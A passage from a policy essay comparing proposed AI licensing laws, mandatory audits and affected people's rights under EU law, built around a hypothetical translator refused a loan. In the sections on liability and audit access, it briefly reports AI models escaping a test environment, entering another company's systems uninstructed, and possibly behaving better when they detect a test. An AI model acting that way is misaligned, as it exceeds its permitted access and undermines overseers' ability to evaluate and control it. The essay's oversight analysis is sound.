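The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would require permission much earlier. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that laboratories would need a permit to work on "advanced" AI short of superintelligence. The department's secretary would define "advanced",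 could move the threshold as the technology changed, and would have full access to the laboratories' computers and buildings. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and employees could be barred from the industry for 10.

| | What needs permission or can be stopped | Who tests or inspects | If the authority does nothing | Claims by people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing needs approval; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The provider and outside evaluators | Release goes ahead | Leaves GDPR rights in place |
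| Malgieri and Pasquale | Sale of high-risk systems | The developer, for a public authority to judge | No sale | Kept alongside the licence |
| 2023 Senate framework | General-purpose models and high-risk uses | The company, with audits by the licensing body | No licence | Private right of action |
| MONITOR | Release of advanced models | Private verification organisations | No release | No special rule reported |
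| SAFE | Internal and external deployment can be blocked | Government staff inside the company | Release can probably go ahead after testing | Liability for models' unintended actions |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Work on "advanced" AI | The new department | No permit | No special rule reported |

None of these bills is likely to become law soon in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

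The American bills mainly address catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or a loss of control. A model could pass every test they require and still misread a freelancer's bank statement. Only the 2023 framework and the proposal by Malgieri and Pasquale clearly cover the translator's problem, because they apply to high-risk uses as well as powerful models.

### Does anyone know what to test for?

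*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) is the most thorough critique of licensing. It was written by Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, including Daniel Ho, who had studied the veterans' quality programme. The paper examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and finds that proposals often either fail to fix the harm that prompted them or fix it but undermine another goal. For example, a licence based on dangerous capabilities would do nothing about biased lending. A licence that required both privacy and non-discrimination could be hard for a developer to comply with, since testing for discrimination may require sensitive personal data.

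Guha and colleagues also point out that someone has to turn terms like "fairness" and "dangerous capabilities" into tests before they can be applied. Malgieri and Pasquale's five grounds have this weakness. The law would have to specify which groups to compare, how large a gap is acceptable and how much evidence is enough. The example of 200 applicants shows that the amount of evidence required can determine the outcome.

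The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says more bluntly that the tests "don't exist yet", and uses this to argue for licensing private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to do the work. That doesn't quite follow, because private testers also need something to test for, although competition among them might produce good methods sooner.

One option is to license the company's procedures, as the 2023 framework would have done. An authority can check whether a company has a testing programme before anyone agrees on a passing score. But the licence may then certify only paperwork and improve nothing, as happened with the US veterans' board's quality programme.

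A better reply, to my mind the one that matters for the worst risks, would be that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution.

Releasing a model and waiting for evidence is a poor way to find out whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. This argument for licensing before release is much weaker for models used in lending, where a regulator can compare refusals afterwards and the bank can reverse them.

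### Who gains from a licence?

Critics of licensing fear regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The agency needs experts, most of whom work for those companies, and its officials may hope for jobs there later. To reduce this risk, the 2023 framework would have imposed strict conflict-of-interest rules on the licensing body's staff. In its letter to the Senate, the coalition asked that the government, not the companies, set the standards.

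Companies can also influence the law before an agency exists. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill based on outside audits, and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. This is one journalist's reading of a leaked draft, but it shows why it is hard to judge a company's support for regulation without knowing the details.

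A defender of licensing can argue that even a weak authority would add a check, because providers already write their own risk limits under the EU's Code. But a captured authority could be worse than none, because it would give the provider an official approval to show to customers and courts, and it could delay competitors' licenses.

This second effect worries people who see licences as protection for established companies. If an application costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends a quarter. A high threshold removes most of the problem, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford the application. Stan reported that the Senate negotiators' bill would cover only the most advanced models, and that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies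 that have them. The rules would apply to those three first, but could still delay a fourth company just as it became a serious competitor.

Guha and colleagues add that a single AI regulator would overlap with agencies that already supervise banks, medicines and employers. They see more promise in requiring companies to report harmful incidents and in government-supervised outside audits, which would let the government learn about the risks without first building a large agency. The objection about overlap applies most to a new department of the kind Sanders wants. A licensing office that dealt only with frontier models would overlap less, but it would leave biased lending to the existing agencies.

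### The cost of waiting

Delay costs something even when the authority is honest and competent, because people go without a useful model while it works. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous fault its developer missed, d the chance that the review finds it, and H the harm it would otherwise cause. If the review takes t months and each month without the model costs society c, the review is worth its delay when:

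p × d × H > c × t

Suppose a review takes three months and each month of delay costs $20 million, for a total of $60 million. If there is a 2% chance of a fault that would do $10 billion of harm, and the review finds half of such faults, it prevents $100 million of expected harm and is worth the delay. If the fault would do $1 billion of harm, the review prevents $10 million of expected harm and isn't worth the delay. This is the case for licensing only a few very capable models.

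The least certain number is d. If reviewers miss every fault, as the veterans' board's reviewers in effect did, no amount of potential harm justifies the delay. Supporters of licensing tend to assume that reviewers will find the faults. A longer queue also increases what a developer loses by reporting a problem that would send the model back for another review.

### Models that anyone can download

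Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. The authority can withdraw the licence, but it can't delete the copies, and conditions such as monitoring or limiting access to vetted users no longer work. For these models, licensing before release has an advantage over later enforcement because the authority can act while it can still stop the model from spreading.

Licensing also has its greatest drawbacks for open models. An authority that can't undo an approval will want much stronger proof, which some developers of these models could never supply. Researchers and small companies would then lose models they can examine and adjust. In the lending example, a software firm with its own copy of the weights could have corrected the misreading of freelance income without waiting for the provider.

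An exemption for open models would give developers a reason to publish weights to avoid the licence. A national licence also has little effect on weights that a foreign developer has already put online, although the authority could forbid domestic companies to build products on them. A compromise would be to require approval only for open models capable enough that misuse could be catastrophic, but this again depends on having tests that can identify them.

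### Could a licence protect the provider from lawsuits?

If a victim sued a provider, the provider would point out that the government had examined and approved the model. Two US Supreme Court decisions on medical products show that whether this defeats the claim depends mainly on the wording of the law.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst inside a patient during heart treatment. The FDA had approved the catheter before sale, through a type of review that took the agency an average of 1,200 hours. The law on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from federal ones. The Court held that a duty enforced through a lawsuit counts as such a requirement, so the patient's claims failed. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug and its label, but drug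 law had no similar clause, and the Court let the musician's damages award stand. The manufacturer remained responsible for its warnings and could have strengthened them.

So a thorough federal review can leave victims with fewer legal remedies than before if Congress also bars states from adding their own requirements. Hashim and colleagues report that neither MONITOR nor SAFE overrides stronger state laws, which makes a result like the one in *Riegel* less likely. A court might still reject a claim if the licence had required the conduct that the victim called careless. The risk is greater under the Senate negotiators' draft, which Stan reported would override state AI laws, though much would depend on whether the final text preserved ordinary lawsuits.

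SAFE would itself make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits the Hugging Face case very well, since OpenAI's models entered its systems without anyone telling them to. In the translator's case, the model misread her bank statements, but the bank set the threshold and refused her, so a court might well find that the model took no action against her.

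Hashim and colleagues describe approval and outside testing as MONITOR's main features and mention no comparable rule on liability. Barrett and Wilkins describe the Ban Superintelligence Act's bans, permits and criminal penalties, which punish a developer without compensating anybody. A House Democrat has proposed separate legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

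Even where the law allows a claim, a licence can make it harder to win. In a negligence case, US courts generally treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of care, though not as conclusive proof. A jury may hesitate to call a company careless when government experts tested the model and approved it. But the licence application can also give the victim evidence that would otherwise be very hard to get, such as the provider's statement that it had never tested the model on irregular incomes, or had tested it and found a gap. Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal to publish the justification would give her access to at least a summary of it.

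None of the bills would remove a right to have the bank reconsider its decision, but a licence could weaken such a right in practice. A loan officer who knows the government has approved the model may trust the model's assessment of the translator's income over the translator's own account.

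## Mandatory audits by outside bodies

Under an audit law, a company can release its product without permission but must submit to an outside examination. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the EU began requiring them of the largest online platforms at about the same time, so both offer evidence of how audits work in practice. Congress is considering audits for frontier developers, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026.

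### What an audit can establish

Suppose a law required an audit at some point in the chain that led to the translator's refused loan. An auditor of the model provider's governance would check whether the provider had a procedure for finding bias and had followed it. If the procedure didn't require tests on freelancers, the provider could pass even though its model misreads irregular income. An auditor who tested the model itself could find the misreading, but would have to think to test how it reads bank statements, one of the thousands of things it can do. The lending tool is easier to audit because it has one purpose and the bank's records show who was refused. But an audit of the tool would reveal little about other products built on the same model.

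The result also depends on the criteria. The lender in the earlier example, which refuses 20% of freelancers and 12% of comparable salaried applicants, would fail a five-point limit. American employment lawyers often use the four-fifths rule instead. If one group succeeds less than 80% as often as the most successful group, the difference warrants investigation. Here 80% of freelancers and 88% of salaried applicants get the loan:

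80 ÷ 88 ≈ 0.91

The lender passes comfortably, on the same data that failed the other test.

An audit's reliability also depends on who chooses the files the auditor sees. Suppose a provider has run 40 internal evaluations, and two of them revealed a serious fault. If the provider chooses which ten files to hand over, the auditor may see neither of those two. An auditor who picks ten at random has a 44% chance of seeing at least one of them, and picking 20 raises the chance to 76%.

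If only the company's board reads the audit report, the company may fix the problems, but nobody outside can check whether it did. If the company has to publish the report, customers and regulators can use it, but the company also has more reason to keep the audit's scope narrow. Penalties for a bad result also make a lenient auditor more valuable to a company that chooses and pays its own auditor.

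### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers employers in the city that use software to score or rank people for jobs or promotion. Every year the employer must hire an independent auditor to compare how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The employer must post the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

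The auditor reports an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If the software selects 30% of men and 21% of women for interviews, the ratio for women is 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can keep using the software as long as it publishes the ratio, although someone suing under federal discrimination law could use the figure as evidence.

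For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. It applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, so two companies can use identical software and only one of them will need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. When a report is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the employer broke the law or never had to follow it, a problem Wright and colleagues call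 "null compliance."

The published results also look too good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail that rule. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more, so an employer with a bad result may find it cheaper to break the audit law by withholding the audit.

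The sample was limited largely to employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants. But reports were still scarce a year later, when Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public one they could find, 44 in total.

Much like Article 22 of the GDPR, Local Law 144 also does not cover the developer. Most employers lease their hiring software, but the city has power only over local employers, not over software companies based elsewhere. An auditor hired by the employer usually can't see the developer's training data or the software's inner workings. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

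### Who checks the audits?

The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

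The department also relied on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% never reached the department. Wright and colleagues had not heard of any complaints by the time they published, but this doesn't show that job seekers were satisfied, since their complaints may not have reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

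A second public body found the 17 problems by re-examining work that the first had already passed. The US veterans' board had no such check on its accuracy figures until researchers compared them with court decisions.

### The EU's yearly platform audits

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission and pay for an audit every year. The auditor checks whether the service meets its duties under the Act, such as explaining moderation decisions and reducing systemic risks. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who cannot reach an opinion must explain why, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

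Most services fail overall. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round, of which 19 received a negative overall opinion. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive one. But auditors were much kinder about individual duties:

| Opinions on individual duties | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
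| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of results are consistent because one failed duty was apparently enough, in most cases, to make the overall opinion negative. The improvement may be real, but KPMG itself audits some of these platforms, and a shift towards more lenient auditors would produce the same numbers.

In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied the 19 first-round audit reports and found that auditors had identified material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's transparency disclosures. In the second round, platforms most often failed in their duty to tell people promptly what they had decided about reported content and how to contest the decision, and 43% of the reports gave a negative opinion on this duty. Such audits can protect individual challenges by checking whether people are told in time how to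 bring them.

### When auditors decline to give an opinion

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risk for four of the 19 services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) because the European Commission was investigating them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists a total of 14 provisions that the accounting firm EY skipped for Facebook. In the second round, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, again because of the investigations.

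The auditors reasoned that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip a duty for this reason, and points out that EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. I find the auditors' argument weak because almost any opinion could conflict with evidence somebody else holds, and because accepting the argument removes the audit where there is most reason to want one.

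One firm, FTI Consulting, did not follow the group's advice. It audited X while the Commission was investigating the platform, and gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risks. X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the investigation, and replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. But Zornetta notes that FTI had found X compliant on giving researchers access to data, even though the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view.

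### Auditing a company against its own definitions

Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. For Facebook's audit, EY therefore copied the text of each duty and used the company's own definitions where the wording was vague. For example, the law requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. An auditor can check whether Facebook meets that deadline without assessing whether 72 hours is soon enough.

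Holznagel would have auditors interpret the law themselves, even if they disagree with one another, because competing readings would help settle what the duties mean. That makes sense in a field with so few established standards, but a company can exploit the disagreement by hiring the auditor with the most lenient reading.

The auditors' treatment of algorithms is the most discouraging part for anyone hoping to audit AI models. EY wrote in its report on YouTube that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte used similar language in other reports. One of EY's reasons was that algorithms can introduce bias and repeat errors, but those risks seem to be a reason to examine the algorithms.

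These audits will soon apply to a service run by a model provider. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The audit will cover ChatGPT as a service to the public, but not a bank's lending tool, even if that tool runs on the same underlying model.

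### Licensed auditors for frontier developers

Illinois has passed a law that requires large frontier developers to undergo outside audits. Charlie Bullock, who researches AI law, thinks it will start a race to the bottom, because auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) attributes this to a state government's lack of capacity to run such a technical programme for companies based elsewhere, rather than to the law's drafting.

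The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would address this by having the government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to audit AI developers. These organisations would also do the testing under the MONITOR Act. A large frontier developer would have to hire one within a year of the law's enactment and have a new audit every six months, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The auditor would check compliance and judge whether the developer's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. The auditor's report would have to describe the methods and materials used, any limits on the work, and any weaknesses found. The Commerce Department's CAISI could order extra audits after an incident or a major change to a model.

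CAISI would also write rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke an auditor's licence. But Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's precautions inadequate. The draft has penalties for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records. A developer that hired an auditor and handed over its records might be free to ignore the findings.

The draft's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, turned this part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it on 23 July. In that version, which the sponsors have since revised, the duties grow with the developer's size. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the thresholds:

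| Developer | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly compliance audit, published with redactions |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

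FRONTIER partly fills the gap that Bullock identified. A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to a model still in testing, where the European Commission's authority is disputed. Less urgent failings carry fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but the summary mentions no duty to carry out an auditor's recommendations.

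The standard itself may be lenient, since precautions need only ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $5 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, so the benefits outweigh it fifty to one, yet many people would not accept that risk. Two careful auditors could easily disagree about whether the model passes.

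Both proposals concern catastrophes, which FRONTIER defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. So, like most of the licensing bills, they would not address the translator's problem. FRONTIER would stop states from adding their own audit rules on catastrophic risk, but states could still regulate how banks and other deployers use AI.

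### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. They promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

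On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This requirement appears to be a response to the summer's testing incidents.

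A company that misses these dates faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. Since those standards are internal, the companies may again write the criteria for their own audits.

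Some of the sharpest criticism has come from auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, and so would gain from stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not say who is qualified to do assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then be paid to approve them. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that without rules, auditors who don't do the work properly will undercut those who do.

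### What an auditor would need to see

OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July. To judge the actual risk, an auditor would have needed the environment's configuration, the logs of what the models did, and access to unreleased versions. Questioning the released model would have revealed nothing about how the environment was set up, and the company's safety policy would have described only the intended setup. Choosing which logs to read also matters, for the reason shown by the example of the 40 evaluations.

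Harder questions require deeper access to the model. A model may behave better when it detects a test, so an auditor might want to inspect its internal state or retrain a copy to see what it can do without its safeguards, which requires the weights. European Commission officials can already request all of this. FRONTIER would give verification organisations broad access to documents, including unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, but it is unclear from its summary whether they could run their own tests on the model.

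Deep access increases the risk of theft if outsiders hold copies of the weights, so auditors may have to work on the developer's premises and computers. The Great American AI Act draft would let developers impose reasonable security protocols and limits on access. These measures are sensible, but a developer could also use them to slow down an unwelcome investigation, and an auditor who wants to be rehired may not complain.

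### Can an auditor be independent of its client?

The DSA has fairly strict rules on independence. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, must not accept a fee that depends on the result, and must stop after ten consecutive years. These rules did not prevent X from replacing a critical auditor after one year.

The ten-year limit may even add to the pressure. If an audit costs €1 million a year, a firm that writes a harsh first report risks losing €9 million in later fees. With a three-year limit, it would risk €2 million. But with shorter terms, new auditors would more often have to learn a complicated system from the beginning, and few firms have the expertise. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 platform audits.

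Both American proposals would license auditors, which should remove the worst of them. A developer could still choose the most lenient licence holder, so much would depend on how readily the government revoked licences. FRONTIER would also have Congress's audit office report every year on the verification organisations' independence from the AI industry. A stronger remedy would be for a public authority to assign the auditor and pay the fee from a levy on developers. The auditor would then lose nothing by writing a critical report, provided that the authority itself wanted to hear bad news.

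Independence alone would not prevent box-ticking. Even FTI's critical audit of X dealt mostly with missing procedures and documents, and Albert worries that audits like it could make paperwork the measure of success. Even a fully independent auditor, if asked only to confirm that a provider has a bias policy, would check only that the policy exists. An audit could find the fault behind the translator's refusal only if its terms required tests on realistic applicants and a regulator repeated some of those tests, as the Comptroller repeated New York's reviews.

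### Can affected people use an audit?

A rejected applicant cannot order an audit under any of these laws or proposals. In New York she can complain to the city, but Local Law 144 gives her no right to sue. The Great American AI Act draft would let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and CAISI could respond by ordering an extra audit. A refused loan or job application would not count as such an incident.

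Contributing evidence is more realistic. The EU's audit rules require tests of an algorithm when the auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance, and Holznagel argues that well-founded outside feedback can raise such doubts. Complaint files could be particularly useful. Suppose freelancers make up 15% of a bank's applicants but 70 of the 100 people whose refusals its loan officers reversed. An auditor who saw those figures would know to test how the algorithm treats freelancers. The files exist only because people could contest their refusals, so a law that replaced review rights with audits would deprive auditors of this evidence.

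In principle, affected people can read some of the results. Wright's students clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for audit reports and often found none. None of the reports they did find explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. The EU's reports are public, with redactions, but run to hundreds of pages. *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) offers readers a tool that lets an AI assistant search them. FRONTIER would make the yearly compliance audits public with redactions, but its summary includes no similar commitment for the verification organisations' assessments.

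A clear public report on the misreading of irregular income would help the translator argue that the bank's refusal was part of a pattern. But she would have to find the report herself, because auditors have no duty to trace the people a fault has harmed.

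## What affected people lose when only regulators can act

If its model misreads irregular income, a provider may have to answer to an auditor or an authority, but it does not have to answer to the translator.

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a single person. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a report is not enough, because nobody in particular gets to question it. Bovens was writing about public authorities in the EU, but the definition works for companies too.

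By this standard, the European Commission and its AI Office are a proper forum for model providers, since they can demand answers, find a breach and impose a fine. The translator's bank has to hear her under Article 22 of the GDPR, but it also judges its own decision, so her position is weaker than it may seem. She gets an independent forum only if she complains to the data protection authority or goes to court, as the GDPR allows.

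An individual right to review lets an affected person start the process herself. If only regulators can act, they decide whether anyone looks into cases like hers.

Bovens also treats accountability as coming after the conduct in question. A licensing authority instead questions a company beforehand about what its model will probably do, and it can veto the release. At that stage no bank has used the model to turn anyone down, so the people the model will harm don't yet know that it will harm them and can hardly take part.

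### What she can get from each company

Under current EU law, nearly everything the translator can claim comes from the bank:

| | From the bank | From the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The bank must tell her that it automates such decisions | No duty to tell her anything |
| Reasons | An explanation of how the system used her data | At most, a public summary of the Model Report |
| A hearing | She can state her case and contest the refusal | None; the Commission hears the provider |
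| Correction | The bank can reverse the refusal | The Commission can order a repair, which does not reopen her refusal |
| Compensation | Damages, if the bank broke the GDPR and this caused her a loss | Very unlikely for a refused loan |

A law that relied on supervising the provider and abolished her claims against the bank would leave her with only the right-hand column.

People's right to an explanation of automated decisions has become much stronger since lawyers first argued over whether the GDPR contained one. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough,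 but the Court suggested that telling a person how different data would have changed the result could be.

That kind of explanation would help the translator. If the bank had to tell her that the tool would have approved her if she had received the same yearly income in monthly payments, she would know what to contest. If the bank doesn't know this, it can find out by changing the dates on her statements and running the tool again, without help from the model provider.

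### Has the right to an explanation in the AI Act started?

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right to reasons. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

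Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it adds little for a fully automated refusal. It matters more when a loan officer decides after looking at the tool's risk grade, because Article 22 may not cover that case. The duty again falls on the deployer, not the company that built the model.

It is not clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the law to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which on paper has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and the postponed rules include the one that makes lending software high-risk. A bank can therefore argue that no system is high-risk yet.

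The bank probably has the better argument, although an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", that this annex names software for assessing creditworthiness, and that nobody postponed the annex. Article 111 also exempts the operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers, so the exemption seems to cover the bank's duty to explain.

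The delay could therefore be permanent for many tools. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quoted Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that hiring software sold before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the timetable gives companies an incentive to bring risky systems to market early. The final text sets a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but none for banks.

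The exemption also covers new copies of an old product. According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling the same type and model if the design doesn't change. A software firm might hesitate to replace the model in its lending tool with a better one if the change could bring the whole product under the Act. The rule could discourage the repair that supervision of the model provider is meant to produce.

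### Who may complain, and about whom

Article 85 of the Act lets any person or organisation complain about a suspected breach to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but it doesn't have to decide the complainant's case. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must investigate a complaint to an appropriate extent and report on the outcome, and the complainant can go to court if the authority does nothing for three months.

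The translator would at present have little ground for a complaint under Article 85, because she has to allege a breach of the Act and the duties that the lending tool might breach do not apply until December 2027. Her country may not have its supervision ready either, although member states were supposed to designate authorities by August 2025. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cited a European Parliament briefing that counted eight countries with a notified contact point in March. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the July amendments, still listed only eight, three of them provisional.

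The AI Office runs its own complaint tool for the systems it supervises directly. These are mainly products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI inside very large platforms and search engines. The lending tool in the translator's case comes from a separate software firm, so her complaint goes to a national authority.

Members of the public have no formal way to complain about the model itself. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the model provider's duties. Article 89 gives the right to complain about those breaches to "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. The translator could still write to the AI Office, and officials could investigate on their own initiative, but her letter would have no formal standing.

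According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a downstream provider filing a complaint must explain why it qualifies, give reasons and enough information to assess the alleged breach, and sign the form. It cannot stay anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps the personal data in the file for ten years after closing the case, and that the model provider can get access to the file to defend itself.

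The translator has every reason to complain about the model but no legal right to do so. The software company has that right, but it also has commercial reasons to keep quiet. A small firm may not want to accuse the supplier its product depends on, or to tell its customers, the banks, that its tool misreads bank statements.

Insiders have the safest route for reporting problems. People professionally connected to model providers can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An engineer who had seen the misreading in internal tests could use it. The European criminal law journal eucrim reports that the AI Office gives whistleblowers feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, and that EU rules against retaliation have covered reports about the AI Act since 2 August.

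Members of the public who complain get less back than national authorities or whistleblowers do. When a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a system, the Office must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it won't. A whistleblower gets feedback within months. A member of the public gets a reference number and, if the complaint falls outside the AI Office's remit, a message saying so.

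An equality body could make up for part of this if it chose to take up the matter. National bodies that enforce fundamental rights can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documents kept under the Act, if they need them for their work. If the misreading affected mostly migrants, an equality body could ask for the lending tool's test results, which the translator would struggle to get herself.

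### Can she get compensation?

The AI Act gives nobody a right to damages. Its drafters assumed that other laws would provide one. *Recital 170*, published by the European Commission, states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people harmed by AI systems.

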